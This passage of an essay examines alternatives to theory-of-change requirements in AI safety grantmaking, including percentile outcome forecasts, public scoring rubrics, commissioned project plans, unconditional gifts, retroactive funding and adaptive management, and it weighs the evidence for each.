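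The sample would have to be fairly large. If 30% of AI safety grantees had shelved their theories, the same share as for the strategic plans in San Francisco, an estimate from 100 randomly chosen grantees would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. But the most informative grantees are those for whom an important assumption failed during the year, because only they had to choose between following the plan and following the evidence. If that happened to 30 of the 100, the margin for this group would be about 16 points. Auditors who wanted 100 such cases would need to sample more than 300 grants or wait longer.

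A study could compare grantees of a funder that asks for a theory of change, such as Coefficient Giving, with similar grantees of one that does not, such as Lightcone Commons. If those who had to write a theory were no more likely to notice and respond to a failed assumption, requiring one would look like wasted effort. The two groups would differ in other ways, since applicants choose where to apply. A funder could get a more reliable answer by putting the question on a random half of its application forms.

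## Other ways of asking applicants about impact

Funders could change what they ask for without waiting for an audit. The easiest changes are to the wording of the application form. Van Nostrand suggested about ten such changes in *Grant applications and grand narratives*, after a few hours' thought.

### Accepting a smaller goal

One suggestion is for the form to list goals the funder already values, such as making people who work on existential risk more productive. Applicants would still have to explain how their project would achieve one of these goals, but not why achieving it would help the world. Van Nostrand's friend who organised events could describe what participants got out of them, and let somebody the funder respects explain why that matters.

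This divides the theory of change between the applicant, who knows how the project will work, and the funder, who should know whether more productive researchers would make AI safer. Applicants no longer have to invent the last few steps, but the funder has to have worked them out, and some AI safety funders have written little of this down.

Van Nostrand's example is Guesstimate, a tool for making rough calculations with uncertain numbers. Its creator could easily have told a funder why such calculations are hard and how to make them easier, but would have struggled to say what better calculations would do for the world. Van Nostrand thought a grantmaker in about 2016 should have accepted the first explanation alone, because many people the grantmaker cared about were making these calculations.

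The evidence that this works comes from one case. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for a project whose benefits would be hard to measure. The application named an intermediate goal and left the fund's managers to decide whether they valued it. Van Nostrand took this as mild evidence that the approach works and that application forms don't need to change to allow it. But the applicant was fairly well connected, and someone with fewer connections might not have risked leaving so much out.

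Van Nostrand acknowledged that applicants could also satisfy the wording of a goal but miss its purpose. For example, a project could make researchers more "productive" by getting them to publish papers that nobody needs. Van Nostrand would leave "increase awareness" and "grow the movement" off the list, because growth is useful only if the funder knows what it wants the new people to do.

### Asking for a range of outcomes

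Van Nostrand later added the idea of asking for 5th, 50th and 99th percentile outcomes. The applicant should see a 5% chance of doing worse than the first, an even chance of beating the second, and a 1% chance of beating the third. Suppose somebody wants $30,000 for a website where AI safety researchers can post failed experiments. A vague theory of change might read:

> By helping researchers share negative results, we will accelerate AI safety research and reduce the risk of catastrophe.

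A percentile answer might name a smaller goal, which is to save researchers from repeating experiments that don't work, and then say what could happen within a year:

| Percentile | Outcome after one year |
|---|---|
| 5th | Researchers post five experiments, and nobody reports using them |
| 50th | Researchers post 40 experiments, and four teams tell us they dropped or changed a planned experiment because of one |
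| 99th | Researchers post 400 experiments, and a large AI company has its staff search the site before starting new work |

Nothing that happens during the grant could prove the first version wrong. In the second, the applicant acknowledges that the site may fail and gives the funder something to check. The applicant still includes an ambitious outcome, but puts its chance at one in a hundred.

One result can't show whether an applicant was honest, because even a perfect forecaster's projects fall short of the median half the time. A fund could learn more from many grants. If 40 applicants gave accurate medians, about 20 should beat them. If only eight did, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a result that low would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tries if the projects were independent. The fund could then discount the next year's medians.

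The 99th percentile is much harder to check. Even if all 40 applicants estimated it correctly, there would be only a one-in-three chance that any project exceeded its applicant's estimate. An applicant who wants to impress can therefore move the grand narrative into that estimate, and a funder that hopes for a few enormous successes will care about it most.

Percentiles also leave out the reasons behind the estimates. A reviewer of the website still doesn't know why busy researchers would write up their failures. Funders could ask applicants what is most likely to turn the median outcome into the 5th percentile one, so that applicants state their most important assumption.

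A funder should be more careful about asking applicants to estimate the value of their work. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, an essay of advice to a new grantmaker, says that most people's rough calculations are much worse than their intuition, though its author puts numbers on things whenever possible. Applicants would probably find it easier to predict how many teams will use a website than how much their using it would reduce the risk from AI.

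Lightspeed's promise to ask follow-up questions spares applicants from answering every possible objection in advance, and it let van Nostrand stop at a short answer. Follow-up questions also help a reviewer tell whether the applicant understands a plan that AI may have drafted. But they take staff time, and the promise loses its value if the funder seldom has time to ask them.

### Publishing a scoring rubric

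Green-Lowe wanted funders to change how they judge applicants' answers. In the homelessness grants that Green-Lowe used to referee, a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for helping them increase their income. If a result couldn't be counted, the rubric described it in detail and a panel of independent judges scored each part. The final scores were public.

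Even applicants who have never met a grantmaker then know what matters before they apply. Outsiders can also argue about the weights, which they couldn't do with a fund whose staff recommend what seems best to them. Green-Lowe, for example, complains that one foundation's rubric gives five times as many points for having people with disabilities in leadership as for showing that anyone needs the project.

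One grantmaker objected that applicants would work to raise their scores. If a funder counted an advocacy group's meetings with Congress, the group could schedule hundreds of pointless meetings with less relevant staff. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve their results on it.

Green-Lowe replied that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and keep adding factors until the total score reasonably approximated what it wanted. Many measures are hard to fake. A restaurant can't easily look as if it has washed its dishes without washing them, and a shelter has to put more people in clean beds to raise its count of people sleeping in them. Grantmakers could also overrule the total score if they wrote down why. Green-Lowe thought a five-page rubric would make gaming a $1 million grant not worth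 the trouble, though a one-page checklist would not protect a billion-dollar grant.

This is a good answer for shelters, because a person in a clean bed is close to what the funder wants, but a meeting in Congress is several uncertain steps away from safer AI. Green-Lowe makes the same criticism of research, saying citations are a poor guide to how much a paper helped save the world. Adding more factors doesn't solve this if nobody knows which of them lead to safety. The charity that built toilets accurately counted its beneficiaries and still went wrong.

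The homelessness rubrics could also rely heavily on past performance, which many AI safety applicants don't have. Most of a newcomer's points would have to come from the written plan, and AI can fit a plan to a published rubric in minutes. Scores also don't ensure that judges agree, since the Norwegian reviewers whom Hesselberg and colleagues studied gave numerical scores and still differed widely.

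But keeping the criteria private doesn't prevent gaming either. Applicants tailor their applications to the grantmakers' tastes, and people who know the grantmakers can do this better. The case for publishing criteria is therefore stronger than the case for adding up points. A fund that values disagreement among its managers could have each of them publish their own priorities, as Green-Lowe also suggests.

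### Letting one person plan and another run the project

Kim thinks applications require too much of one person. An applicant has to work out what the field needs, design a project that meets the need, and be the right person to run it. People who are good at the first task usually have important jobs already and don't want to leave them. Kim wants funders to publish detailed plans and invite people to apply to run them, so that reviewers only have to judge whether an applicant can carry out the plan.

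This would remove a common reason for retrofitting, because a planner who won't run the project has no existing staff or activities to justify. Kim's main example is the Launch Sequence, a collection of plans to prepare for advanced AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American policy nonprofit, invited experts to write the first 16 plans in 2025.

In January 2026, IFP opened the project to anyone with an idea. Contributors first send a pitch of 200 to 400 words that explains a problem, why the market won't solve it fast enough, and what to build. If IFP likes the pitch and then a longer outline, its staff and outside experts help the author turn it into a plan of up to 2,000 words. The process takes 8 to 14 weeks. Authors get $10,000 on publication, even if they never work on the project they propose, and someone who supplies only the idea gets $1,000. IFP then introduces authors to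 funders and helps look for someone to lead the project.

IFP says one of the first plans, by Caleb Watney, inspired X-Labs, a US National Science Foundation programme for big research bets. *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026) describes X-Labs as a $1.5 billion initiative. Adam Russell runs the programme, so one person wrote the plan and another carried it out. But many of the other successes IFP lists are authors building their own solutions, and IFP says it is especially excited about proposals from people who plan to lead the project themselves. Its record is therefore better evidence for paying people to plan carefully than for separating planners from leaders.

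The process is also slow. By September 2026, the public list in IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) included only one plan dated after the January call, though others may have been in progress. That plan was about getting precision medicines to the right place in the body.

A leader may also care less about someone else's plan. The San Francisco charities were more likely to keep using a plan if a wide group had helped write it. Charity Entrepreneurship pairs founders with ideas that other people chose, but it also trains them. A funder could reduce the risk by letting a new leader spend the first month revising the plan.

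Some versions of Kim's idea take less work. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a $10 million call for proposals that closed in October 2026, explains why countries other than the US and China matter to AI safety and which projects the funders want. Because the funder has already written much of the theory of change, applicants can concentrate on their part of it, and the first application should take under an hour.

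In its 2026 call for new global health funds, Coefficient Giving said it was more interested in ideas than in an applicant's ability to host a fund, and that it would help find a suitable host organisation. But it wanted successful individual applicants to work full-time as the "general manager" for an entire problem, so the person who planned the work would also lead it.

*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* gives a reason for funders to put effort into creating projects. Moving $1 million from an ordinary project to one ten times as good produces $9 million of extra value, while moving it to one 1.5 times as good produces only $500,000. The arithmetic is right, but the larger gain depends on the grantmaker recognising the exceptional project in advance. The essay also warns that most great ideas come from a grantmaker's network, so an outsider with a good plan might still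 need an application form.

### Gifts without applications

A funder can also choose not to ask about impact. General support is a grant that the recipient may spend on anything within its mission, so the applicant doesn't have to tie the money to a particular chain of results. MacKenzie Scott, who gave more than $19 billion in five years, went further by giving mostly to organisations that never applied. Her team researched them quietly, and the gifts often came as a surprise. Organisations that didn't know they were being considered couldn't tailor a theory of change to her. According to the Center for Effective Philanthropy (2023), the gifts came with few, if any, reporting requirements.

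The Center for Effective Philanthropy studied the recipients for three years. In the first year, 277 nonprofits responded (Fortune, 2022). In the second, 632 responded (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023), and the researchers also interviewed 40 leaders. For the final report, *Breaking the Mold*, Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues (2025) invited more than 1,900 recipients to take a survey in mid-2024, and 813 leaders (43%) replied. They also compared recipients' tax filings with those of up to 1,666 nonprofits that had received nothing from Scott but had similar budgets, fields and sources of income.

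The median gift was $5 million, or 77% of the recipient's budget for the previous year, while the median grant from the larger foundations in the center's data is $123,000. Seventy percent of the leaders said the gift had significantly strengthened their ability to achieve their mission or would do so, and another 23% said "moderately". Two years after the gift, recipients' spending had grown by nearly 50%, compared with about 25% in the other group, and their reserves would cover twice as many months of spending.

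Two percent of the leaders reported a major challenge with the gift, 17% reported a minor one, and 7% expected a lot of difficulty covering the continuing costs of what it had paid for. In a separate survey of 243 foundation leaders, 62% of those who answered named this kind of funding cliff as one of the approach's greatest drawbacks.

The gifts also made some recipients less dependent on what other funders wanted. About half of the leaders said the money let them take risks they would not otherwise have considered. After the gift, 29% looked for funding that fitted their strategy better, and 10% turned down at least one grant because it did not fit. Refusing an outsider's demands is one of Meyer and Rowan's alternatives to decoupling, and an organization with large reserves can afford to do it.

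The study doesn't show that doing without applications helped Scott choose better or recipients achieve more. A gift worth 77% of an organisation's annual budget should improve its finances whether or not it had to apply. A fair test would give similar sums to two groups and ask only one of them for a theory of change. The researchers also didn't match recipients and comparison organisations on everything Scott's team looked for, which included stable finances, track records and evidence of results. Their tax data cover 1,087 recipients before the gift but only 512 two years afterwards.

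Nonprofit leaders mostly judged their own success, and may have hoped for another gift. About a third collected no information on the gift's effects on the people they serve, while 24% did an impact evaluation and 2% a randomised trial. The center received $10 million from Scott, though it paid for the study with other donors' money. Thirty-six percent of the foundation leaders said they didn't know whether Scott's approach made nonprofits more effective. The study is still good evidence that established nonprofits can handle a large gift with no conditions, which many funders had doubted.

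Scott's method also moves work from the applicant to the funder, whose team has to find and research the recipients. That is easier with organisations like these, which had a median staff of 50, than with a researcher who has a new idea.

Smaller funders can offer open-ended funding but still push applicants to commit to specific projects. Van Nostrand recalls that in 2022, when AI safety money was plentiful, people would make such offers and then ask for examples of possible projects. Next they wanted the examples to be clearer and more obviously valuable, on forms that seemed to turn them into promises. Van Nostrand turned these offers down because accepting would have meant committing to several months of work planned in a few hours.

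### Paying after the work

Retroactive funding means paying for work once it is finished, so applicants have no forecast to exaggerate. Van Nostrand thought this might be the best way to fund people who do many small projects, and probably more important than rewording a form. In a related scheme, people issue "impact certificates", which are claims to the credit for a piece of work, and funders can buy these certificates later. A reader of Kim's essay said it is much easier to tell whether someone did a good job than whether they will.

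Someone has to pay for the work before the funder does. Suppose a project costs $20,000 and has a one-in-four chance of producing something a funder will buy. The funder would have to pay at least $80,000 for each success to make such projects worth attempting, and a typical applicant would have to cover the cost of several failures first. Van Nostrand could afford this risk, but many people can't. Investors could cover the early costs in return for a share of the payment, but they would want to know how the project was supposed to succeed, so the applicant might have to write a theory of change for them instead.

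The funder also has to recognise success. This is fairly easy with a finished software tool. But if an AI safety law passes, several groups may claim credit, and it may take years to learn whether the law did any good. The funder could also reward a reckless project that happened to turn out well. Neither van Nostrand nor Kim's reader offered evidence from a working scheme.

### Revising the theory on a schedule

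Aid workers have more experience with changing what happens after the award. In *Theories of Change*, Valters (2015) drew on earlier research and a workshop to propose four principles for this. Staff should treat the theory as a continuing process rather than a document to finish, and they should put learning first. Local partners and the people a programme serves should help shape the theory. Staff should also use it as a compass, not a map, because nobody knows enough at the start to plan the whole route.

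For example, researchers know that fewer mothers die when women give birth in health centres, but they don't know what will persuade women in a particular district to go to one. Valters would keep the goal and test several theories about how to reach it. Staff could write short diaries of changes and problems, and the organisation would save old versions of the theory to show what it had learned. The funder would hold a programme accountable for how much it had learned and how it had adapted. This approach is often called adaptive management.

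Some large government donors have accepted frequent changes to a plan. Under a partnership with Australia's foreign ministry from 2012 to 2015, several Asia Foundation offices held regular "strategy testing" sessions, where staff reviewed recent events, decisions, successes and obstacles and used them to reconsider their theories of change. A British-funded programme in Nigeria, which helped citizens hold state governments to account, went through at least a dozen working versions of its logframe.

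Staff at Hivos rethought some assumptions and improved programmes, but other donors' growing demands limited how far they could go. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, DFID approved a programme to raise poor people's incomes that was free to change its mix of activities. A later review found that pressure to show DFID "value for money" was still pushing the programme to spend on tasks chosen in advance.

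Valters's cases show that staff revised their plans, but they don't show that people in Nigeria or the Philippines were better off as a result. The Asia Foundation and DFID also paid for the workshop and the paper. Even so, this approach is the only alternative here that directly addresses both shelving and lock-in, because staff have a date for reopening the theory and a funder who expects it to have changed.

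### What a small AI safety fund could afford

A hypothetical fund with one full-time manager receives 400 applications a year and makes 50 grants of about $40,000 each. Accepting intermediate goals and asking for percentiles would add almost no work. Half-hour follow-up calls with 100 shortlisted applicants would take 50 hours. The fund could also ask each grantee, six months in, which assumption had turned out wrong and what they had changed. It would promise that an honest answer would not count against them. Reading and answering 50 short replies might take another 17 hours.

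By contrast, one plan like those in the Launch Sequence would take an editor 80 to 140 hours, assuming ten hours a week. Scott's kind of research, or a serious search for projects that ought to exist, would take far more. Large funders should be able to pay for this, but few people investigate AI safety grants full-time.

A rubric costs less. Green-Lowe estimates that a large funder could spend about half a percent of its grant money on designing and explaining one, which for Open Philanthropy would have been at least $600,000 a year. The same share of the invented fund's $2 million would be $10,000, which would pay for a clear page of criteria but not a panel of judges. The fund could offer general support to grantees whose earlier work it knows, and set aside some money to reward finished work by people who never applied.

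A fund this small will sometimes have to decide after a quick look. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* argues that when evaluators are scarce, a funder that investigates every project seriously will miss some great ones. But if a project could do serious damage beyond wasting the money, the fund should still ask for a full theory of change, including the ways the project could make things worse.
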